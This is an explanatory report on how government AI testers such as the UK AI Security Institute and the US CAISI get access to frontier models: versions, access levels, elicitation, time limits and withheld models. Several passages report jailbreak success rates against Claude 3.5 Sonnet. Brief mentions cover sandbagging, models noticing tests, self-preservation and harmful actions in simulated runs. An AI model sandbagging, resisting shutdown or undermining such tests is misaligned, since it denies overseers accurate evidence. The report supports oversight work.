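# Model versions and depth of access given to government AI testers

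## What does it mean to give a government tester access to a model?

Several governments now test the most capable AI models themselves, often before release. Their testers look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and check how well the developer's protections against misuse hold up. They depend on the developer for access to the model. The developer can provide the version customers will get, a variant that no longer refuses harmful requests, or an unfinished version from the middle of training. It can let testers only type questions, or also let them train the model further and see the numbers inside it. These choices affect what a test can find and how informative it is when it finds nothing.

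The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building up a testing staff since November 2023. Its American counterpart, a small office in the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Before the name change, agreements made in May 2026 covered testing of Google, Microsoft and xAI models before release, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Former officials cited in PBS News's *AP sources* (2026) said the center now reports informally to the White House. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

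The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, became involved in AI testing through the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs it and several other agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, and participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the European Union, the European Commission's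 AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### The layers of a deployed system

An AI product is built around a trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next fragment (a token); the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The network's abilities come from training on enormous amounts of text and from later practice on tasks. Developers then train it further to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so it is part of the network, but the network often keeps the knowledge needed to answer those requests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples undid nearly all of the protection.

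The other layers don't change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts at the start of every conversation. Classifiers are separate models that score the user's question, the answer or both, and block or flag what looks harmful. Account enforcement means the company watches for patterns of misuse across conversations and bans customers.

Suppose a tester asks for code that exploits a flaw in a mail server and gets nothing useful. The model may be unable to write the code, or it may be able to but refuse. The system prompt may forbid the subject, or a classifier may have blocked the request or a correct answer. A tester who sees only the reply cannot always tell which of these happened. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that seeing the system prompt alone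 can help distinguish a lack of ability from a rule against answering.

When a company announces that it gave a government "the model", it could mean the bare network, the network with refusal training but no filters, or the production version with every layer in place. It could also mean a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse requests. Any of these can come from an earlier or later checkpoint, a saved state of the network at one point in its training.

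### Capability, propensity and safeguard strength

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it perform. The production version is poorly suited to measuring it because every refusal counts as a failure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this "refusal contamination" and recommend testing capability on versions with minimal safeguards.

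A test of safeguard strength measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the product despite its protections. The tester needs the production version, since that is what an attacker will face. Seeing the classifiers' scores also helps, because the tester can identify attacks that a filter barely caught and develop them further. Account enforcement is harder to test, because an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of safeguards focus on a single system and leave out such company-wide controls.

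Propensity is what a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving its user when that would help it finish a task. Training, including refusal training, shapes these tendencies, so how a helpful-only version behaves is weak evidence of how the release version will behave. The tester needs the release version, with the system prompt and tools it will have when deployed. Seeing the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning towards an answer, can also help the tester tell whether a false statement was deliberate or a mistake.

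A single version cannot serve all of these purposes. If a production model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, the tester learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about what the model would produce if they failed. A high score from a helpful-only version shows what the model can do without safeguards, but not how well the safeguards work. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute therefore asks for both the helpful-only version and the version the company will deploy, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the right to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the tester chooses.

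### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends heavily on how the tester draws out its abilities, which is called elicitation. AISI lists five methods that it uses. Prompt engineering means designing the input, including its wording, examples and accompanying documents. The tester can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how predictable or varied the model's choice of tokens is. Fine-tuning prepares the model for the kind of task in the test, for example by training it on questions and answers from the same field. AISI also counts breaking safeguards as elicitation, because a model still has the abilities that its safeguards block. Finally, AISI builds scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools such as internet access or file management, or that queries it repeatedly and processes its outputs.

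A model's true success rate on a task depends on the elicitation method used. The figure that matters for risk is the highest rate that a capable and determined attacker could reach with any method available to them. A tester finds the highest rate among only the methods it tried, so if the attacker could use those methods too, the test result is a lower bound on capability. Access determines which methods the tester can try. Without fine-tuning rights, it cannot try any method that involves further training, although a thief who stole the weights could.

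Testers can also miss a capability by chance. If a model fails a task in all of a hundred independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can make a thousand attempts and recognise a success will almost certainly get one. A cap on queries therefore also limits access, and Charnock and colleagues warn that such caps can keep testers from reaching statistically significant results.

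A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. One sound demonstration is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure may be a false negative, a result that misses an ability the model has. This can happen because the tester used weak methods, a safeguard interfered, or the model performed below its ability (sandbagging). AISI writes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim results close to the best a well-motivated actor could achieve.

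Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. A tester who tunes prompts on the same tasks used for scoring will get an inflated score, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. Errors in automatic grading can also inflate a score. A high score on test questions does not measure real harm, and AISI warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone because they do not mirror how people use these systems.

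### The access ladder

Most writing on access concerns outside evaluators in general, including private ones, but the distinctions also apply to governments. Casper and colleagues took their distinctions from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of the next tokens or some of the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text). With white-box access, the auditor has full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (figures that show how a small change would alter the result), and can fine-tune it.

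Each deeper level of access allows new techniques. With queries alone, testers can run test sets, write attacks by hand and search for attacks by trial and error. Token probabilities can guide that search, since they show whether a change of wording made a forbidden answer more likely. Gradients let a computer calculate promising attacks directly, and activations let researchers look for signs of what the network represents. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

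"Outside-the-box" access is a separate category. It covers information about how the developer made and deployed the system: training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Even complete access to the network does not provide this information. AISI asks for some of it, namely regular discussions with the company's own evaluators and the internal test results, which it uses to calibrate its own tests.

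Casper and colleagues argue mainly that testers can find failures by querying a model but cannot show that there are none, because they can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Understanding the model's internal computations could in principle provide evidence that failures are absent. They admit that nobody yet knows how to analyze a large model's internals thoroughly, and that some black-box attacks, including prompts written by people, are among the most effective against language models. The wider choice of methods is a stronger reason for deeper access than any guarantee that studying the internals can now provide.

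Charnock and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of a tester's access: access to the model, information about it, and time. These dimensions interact. Extensive documentation is of little use to a tester with four days to read it, while token probabilities can save time because estimates based on them need fewer samples. But one dimension does not replace another. Even a tester who has the whole training set would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, by querying the model. The paper uses the three dimensions to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one below.

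| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning; choice of sampling algorithm; token probabilities; classifier responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities); fine-tuning with a custom training objective; full access to classifiers |
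| Training data | Topics and sources left out; dual-use topics included; model specification; domains covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of datasets; how the developer selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data access; sampling settings | Design of the agent scaffolding |
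| Internal tests | Company's assertions about its results and methods | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of measures; design of filters and refusal logic; performance figures | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety datasets, including attack prompts; rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

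Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to deploy depends on the result. They match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods). This matching is their own interpretation, and they expect it to need revision. The boundaries between levels are not always clear. For example, their general list of methods puts viewing activations under grey-box access, but AL2, the grey-box level, does not include it.

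Authors also differ in what they call white-box and grey-box access. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box unless the tester can also change the training objective. Brundage and colleagues place custom fine-tuning and helpful-only versions outside the black-, grey- and white-box categories, and count chain of thought as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but no access to the network's internals.

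This problem is worst with the label "black-box". Charnock and colleagues apply it to helpful-only versions, to raw chain of thought and to tests with the classifiers off, because in each case the tester only sends and reads text. Two institutes could therefore each report, after black-box tests, that a model could not write the mail-server exploit, even though one tested the production version with its filters on and never saw the reasoning, while the other tested a helpful-only version with no filters and read its full chain of thought. The first institute's result may only reflect a refusal or a blocked reply, whereas the second's is real but incomplete evidence that the model lacks the skill.

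## What have government testers received so far?

Government testers were receiving unreleased models by mid-2024. When Anthropic launched the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, it said the UK institute had tested a "near-final" model and shared its results with the American institute. A commentator inferred in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that this access was "maximally shallow", because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Silence is weak evidence, but the commentator also noted that Anthropic's model card described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testing groups turn safety protections down or off.

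### The joint tests of late 2024

Two long technical reports from late 2024 show in more detail what government testers had to work with. The UK institute wrote both with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), later renamed CAISI. One report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The other (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. For each model, the two institutes ran separate tests, discussed methods and findings with each other, and gave the developer early results before release. Anthropic confirmed the tests in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and OpenAI did so in its *o1 System Card* (2024). OpenAI wrote only that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", and left their results out of the card.

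The institutes describe a single version of the upgraded Sonnet, with its refusals in place. In their disclaimer they call it a pre-deployment version and warn that an updated model may give different results. In their methods section they say it is the model that Anthropic then sold through its API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The tested network was therefore probably the released one, but the institutes do not say whether Anthropic changed anything around it between the test and the launch.

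Because the model's refusals were switched on, the institutes could test its safeguards. UK AISI used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals) that it had written for the previous Sonnet, without adjusting it for the upgraded one. On part of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the upgraded Sonnet complied in 77.8 per cent of single attempts. With five attempts per request, it complied at least once on 97.8 per cent of requests. UK AISI also tried a simple template against agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in steps. The template raised compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 per cent.

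US AISI had similar success with four attacks, most of them based on public techniques. It had another model score each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98 per cent of the answers got the lowest score, while under each attack at least half scored 4 or 5. US AISI and UK AISI's shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, adds that a developer may have other protections and that these results alone cannot determine the model's risks. The institutes tested only the protections built into the system, not measures such as account bans.

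UK AISI also checked whether its jailbreak made the model less capable. Sonnet's accuracy on a set of difficult but harmless science questions barely fell, from 60.6 per cent without the attack to 60.1 per cent with it. A jailbreak like this one gives a tester a rough substitute for a helpful-only version. The substitute is rough because a model can keep its skill on harmless questions and still give poorer answers to harmful ones. With a helpful-only Sonnet, UK AISI could have made the comparison on the harmful requests.

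For most of the capability tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a task and a list of tools, then carried out each command it proposed and returned the result, until the model finished or ran out of steps. In US AISI's cyber tests, Sonnet had ten attempts at each of 40 public challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It solved 32.5 per cent of the challenges at least once, compared with 35 per cent for the best older model. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Sonnet solved 90 per cent of those that experts had rated as suitable for a technical person without security training, and 36 per cent of those they had rated at the level of a security apprentice.

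UK AISI then examined some of the failures by hand. Its staff gave the model hints, or corrected its steps when it got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. In one task, the model had to take over an administrator's account by tampering with a cookie, a piece of data that a website stores in the browser. Sonnet could not write a working attack even after UK AISI gave it the right strategy and part of the code. Failure after that much help is better evidence of inability than ten automated failures, and the method requires only ordinary queries.

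The institutes say users might get more out of the upgraded Sonnet than the institutes did, because they had the model for a limited period and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. UK AISI also tried only one agent design in its cyber tests, which included no tasks at the level of state-backed hackers. It did not publish its biology results.

OpenAI gave the institutes an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version and made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes' staff changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Some faults remained after they ran all the tests, so they made further corrections and ran everything again. The institutes write that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they make no claim about any other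 version of o1. An early checkpoint can therefore produce failures that are unrelated to the model's underlying ability and may be gone by release.

After the repairs, o1 solved 45 per cent of US AISI's public challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model. It was still solving new tasks late in its attempts, after the other models had levelled off. US AISI had found that cutting the upgraded Sonnet's limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1 per cent. The 100-message limit may have held o1 back more.

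In UK AISI's own cyber tests, o1 scored slightly below the upgraded Sonnet on the easier tasks, at 79 against 90 per cent. On the apprentice tasks, the institutes give two figures for o1, 46 per cent in their summary and 36 per cent in the detailed results. There were so few tasks that a single success changes the score noticeably. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36 per cent on 14 apprentice tasks in the November report and 46 per cent on 13 in the December report, which works out at five tasks solved and then six. UK AISI wrote that limited time and testing kept it from assessing "the ceiling of capabilities" for o1.

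The institutes did not test o1's safeguards. They give no reason, but testing a version with incomplete protections would have revealed little about the released product. It is also unclear whether they saw all of o1's reasoning. In the Sonnet report, they write that most models' output began with a chain of thought and ended with a proposed action, but in the o1 report they mention only receiving the model's output at this step. Specialists from US AISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (the US agency for civilian cyber defence) read transcripts of o1's attempts, but the institutes do not say whether these included the raw reasoning.

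### Snapshots and models without safeguards, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 AISI and CAISI helped Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in their safeguards. For this work the companies provided non-public tools and details of the safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and both then described concrete improvements, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

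AISI also tested early checkpoints in later work. In November 2025 it published findings on misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. A snapshot is awkward for studying propensity because later training can still change the model's tendencies.

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cyber skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier ones. AISI later received a newer checkpoint and reported that it completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks. The checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the most advanced systems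 can do.

CAISI made its broadest public statement about access on 5 May 2026, when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards so it could measure abilities relevant to national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part.

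AISI had asked for helpful-only versions in 2024. By 2026 its American counterpart, CAISI, commonly received something similar, but CAISI's description of safeguards as "reduced" could cover a wide range of models. One might be a production version with a single filter switched off, which would still refuse many requests. CAISI did not name the developers or models. The 40 evaluations may include several tests of the same model, as well as tests done after release.

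AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release in September 2026. It reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on. AISI ran these simulations with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). Switching off the classifiers does not by itself remove a model's refusals.

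### The record by model

In the table below, "not disclosed" means the institutes give no information on the point in their account of their methods, not that the developer refused. A dash means the point is open, and a full test report or the developer's system card may settle it. For models with published weights, the table shows what anyone who holds the weights can do, whether or not the testers did it.

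| Model | Tester | Version | Safeguards | Reasoning visible | Fine-tuning | Token probabilities or internals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | UK AISI | Near-final | – | – | – | – | *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | UK AISI, US AISI | Pre-deployment, probably the released network | On | Yes, in ordinary output | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | US AISI and UK AISI |
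| o1 (December 2024) | UK AISI, US AISI | Early version | Incomplete | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot | – | – | – | – | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | UK AISI | At least two checkpoints | – | – | – | – | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AISI | – | – | – | – | – | AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI | Pre-release | Cyber classifiers off in one test | – | – | – | The Next Web |
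| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK AISI had no access | None | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | See below |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | UK AISI | – | – | – | – | – | See below |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | UK AISI | Published weights | Removable | Yes | Possible | Available | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open weights) | UK AISI | Published weights | Removable | Yes | Possible | Available | AISI |
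| Kimi K3 (open weights) | UK AISI, CAISI | Published weights | Removable | Yes | Possible | Available | AISI |

The most important gap is in the deeper forms of access. The general methods sections of the two 2024 reports describe testers sending text, reading replies and adjusting ordinary settings such as temperature. They mention no fine-tuning of Sonnet or o1 and no access to those models' token probabilities or activations. UK AISI's account of its safeguard tests mentions token probabilities only for the separate model that graded the answers. CAISI's May 2026 statement covers safeguards but not fine-tuning or internals, and AISI describes the access in its 2025 collaborations only as "in-depth model access".

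These documents contain no case in which a government tester fine-tuned a closed model or read its token probabilities or activations. It may still have happened, since "in-depth" access could include any of these things and CAISI may do part of its work in classified settings. AISI has also published research on "white box control", which uses a model's internals, but researchers can do such work on open-weight models without any developer's help. There is too little evidence to conclude that government testers have this access or that developers have refused it.

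### The models withheld from the UK in 2026

American developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 that access turned out to depend on the US government as well. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved organisations only, and AISI was not among them. AISI had never before been left out of the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June the US government had already imposed temporary export restrictions that kept foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. British officials now worried that protectionism would spread among American developers.

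Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, but its reported comment did not include a reason. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

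On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier.

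The evidence that the Mythos 5.1 case was the first result of this policy is circumstantial, although Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the request. Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before the Politico story, the news reports give no date for the request, and Anthropic did not mention one. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits the official's description only if US agencies had tested Astra first, which is possible but unconfirmed.

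A rule that US agencies test first can do harm even if the foreign tester eventually gets the model. If the American review lasts until the launch, AISI loses its chance to report problems before customers have the product. After the launch, it can buy access like any customer, but only to the production version. It is also unclear what the American agencies receive during their review, since the White House's testing framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News.

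The restriction did not last long. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, presents this as a reversal by Washington that Narayan had lobbied for. He did not name all the models, so the announcement left unclear whether AISI would now receive Mythos 5.1. He also did not say which versions AISI was testing or whether their safeguards were on.

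Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and the known interruption was short. But the interruption showed that a tester with good relations with every developer can still lose access if the developers' own government decides to restrict it. CAISI does not face this risk with American models, although it too relies on agreements with the companies.

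### Open-weight models

A government tester needs nobody's permission to examine a model whose developer has published the weights. The tester can download the model, run it on its own computers and keep the copy for as long as it likes, since no company or foreign government can take it back. The copy has no company filters unless the tester adds them. The tester can also train away the refusals, read every token of the reasoning, and record the token probabilities and activations.

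AISI and CAISI have both tested models of this kind from Chinese developers. Their joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. That month AISI also reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

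Testers who have a model's weights can also answer questions that they couldn't answer through queries alone. In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose training data had been filtered to exclude dangerous material. The filtering worked as a safeguard and was selective in what it removed, but it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. An evaluator who could only query a closed model would have seen that the safeguard worked but could not have found out how easily someone could undo it.

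Open weights come without outside-the-box information such as the training data. Unless the developer cooperates, the tester also cannot start until the day of release, when other people can already download the same files. A dangerous finding then can help governments prepare defences, but the developer cannot withdraw the copies people have made. A tester of a closed model can report a danger while the developer can still delay the launch, but has only the access the developer chose to give.

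## Is the tested version the one that is released, and is there time to test it?

A government that tests a closed model before launch rarely gets the finished version. Developers keep training until shortly before release, so the model may change after testers receive it. Some safeguards are also added late. The version of o1 that OpenAI gave the two institutes still lacked some of its planned protections. The launch date depends on commercial plans, and Charnock and colleagues note that short test periods help developers meet their release deadlines. A tester who waited for the final version might have only a few days with it, or none.

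Labels such as "early" and "late" don't show how close a tested version was to the released one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the snapshots shared with outside testers as late, but AISI's summary in the same document refers to "an early snapshot". AISI received that snapshot on 22 September 2025, a week before the launch.

The known difference between the tested and released versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was in their safeguards. AISI published cyber results for the model on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after its release. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had already warned in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had switched off the cyber safeguards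 and that its results did not reflect public use.

### What can change, and which findings it affects

| Change between test and release | Findings that may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Weights, through further training | Failures at a task; rates of deception and other propensities; refusal rates; which jailbreaks work |
| System prompt | Propensities and refusal rates |
| Tools and agent software | Failures at tasks of many steps; propensities when the model acts as an agent |
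| Reasoning budget (how many tokens the model may spend on a task) | Failures at long or difficult tasks |
| Filters and account rules | Safeguard strength |

A developer can change a product's filters without changing the underlying model. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do work that Fable 5.1 blocks. A capability test of the model without filters would therefore apply to both products, while a test of how well the filters work would apply only to the product tested.

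A model's token budget can matter as much as its training. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate how long a task the models can handle. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. If a developer raises the token budget at launch, the released model could succeed at a task it failed in testing, without any further training.

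A model's propensities can change a lot between versions. Ticong reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of simulated runs and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. These were separate releases, and a late checkpoint will usually be closer to the final version than they were to each other, but a tester who measured only the checkpoint cannot know how close it was.

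If an early checkpoint can write a working exploit, the released model probably can too, because refusal training tends to hide a skill without erasing it. A failure is weaker evidence about the released model, since a few more weeks of training may be enough for the next checkpoint to succeed.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April and May 2026, AISI reported results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same task, "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The first checkpoint finished the attack in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. The newer one, reported in May, finished it in six of ten.

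The comparison is fair only if the test settings were the same. They were probably similar, because AISI gives the same number of runs and the same limit of 100 million tokens in both accounts. But AISI doesn't say in either account which agent software it used for the attack. In the May account, it mentions a simple scaffold, but only for its shorter tasks.

Even with identical settings, ten runs each are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better. The first checkpoint succeeded three times and the newer one six times. If both were equally able, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes out of ten to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 runs of each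 checkpoint for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The newer checkpoint also did better on "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. It completed the attack in three of ten runs, while the first checkpoint never did. AISI does not say how many times the first checkpoint tried. If it also had ten attempts, the difference on this task alone gives p ≈ 0.21, and pooling both tasks gives about 0.08. The pooled result is suggestive, but it treats two quite different attacks as one.

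Stronger evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's, into one index, and distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. The early checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5, while the April version was much stronger, roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (range 3 to 13 months).

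Epoch AI also attributes the "Cooling Tower" successes to the April version. If that is right, AISI's first results, which it published after the 7 April announcement, were for a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners already had. Epoch AI adds that people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the early checkpoint.

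### How long testers have had

AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects later figures from developers' system cards. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so the figures below are less certain than the cards themselves.

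| Model | Launch | AISI's time | US centre's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Less than a week | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 8 days, from 13 November | One week, including at least 2–3 days of attacks on safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | One week |

Private testers have sometimes had more time. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 and received its first checkpoint four weeks before release. miclchen says this appears to be the longest documented access period among recent models. The list leaves out models whose access periods were not disclosed, so it may not be typical of the industry. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the US centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in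 August why the centre's reports on AI systems were no longer public.

AISI got useful results from its few days with Sonnet 4.5. In 16.6 per cent of AISI's scenarios, the snapshot mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1. It also acted to preserve itself less often than either earlier model. However, AISI called this work preliminary and had taken only initial steps to check the self-preservation finding. It was still trying to make the scenarios more realistic.

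Apollo Research, a private group that tests for deception, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, according to the system card, as quoted by miclchen.

### What a short test period leaves out

The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its testing timetable in 2024. Its staff divide testing into three tiers and move to the next tier when a result is worrying or surprising.

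Tier 1 consists of automated tests across many areas. They take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. AISI says the tests' accuracy is low and that it has little confidence they show the most a model can do. In Tier 2, which takes another one to two weeks, staff tune the elicitation to the model, develop new attacks, read individual successes and failures closely and bring in some outside experts. Tier 3 can take several weeks. It includes full attacks by experts and can include uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

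The three working days for Opus 4.6 would cover Tier 1 tests but probably not the checks and the report. Eight days could cover Tier 2 if AISI started it without waiting for a Tier 1 result to justify it. If it waited, the result that should trigger deeper tests might arrive when access was about to end. AISI described the tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, and did not yet know how far results from one tier could stand in for those from a higher one. If Tier 1 missed a dangerous ability, that ability would not trigger the later tiers.

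Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually lack time for elicitation work such as designing new tests, adapting old ones, building agent software suited to the model or rerunning tests that failed. They are mostly limited to basic prompting, standard attacks and public benchmarks. These methods can find obvious weaknesses, but if the model fails a task, testers learn only that it failed with generic tools.

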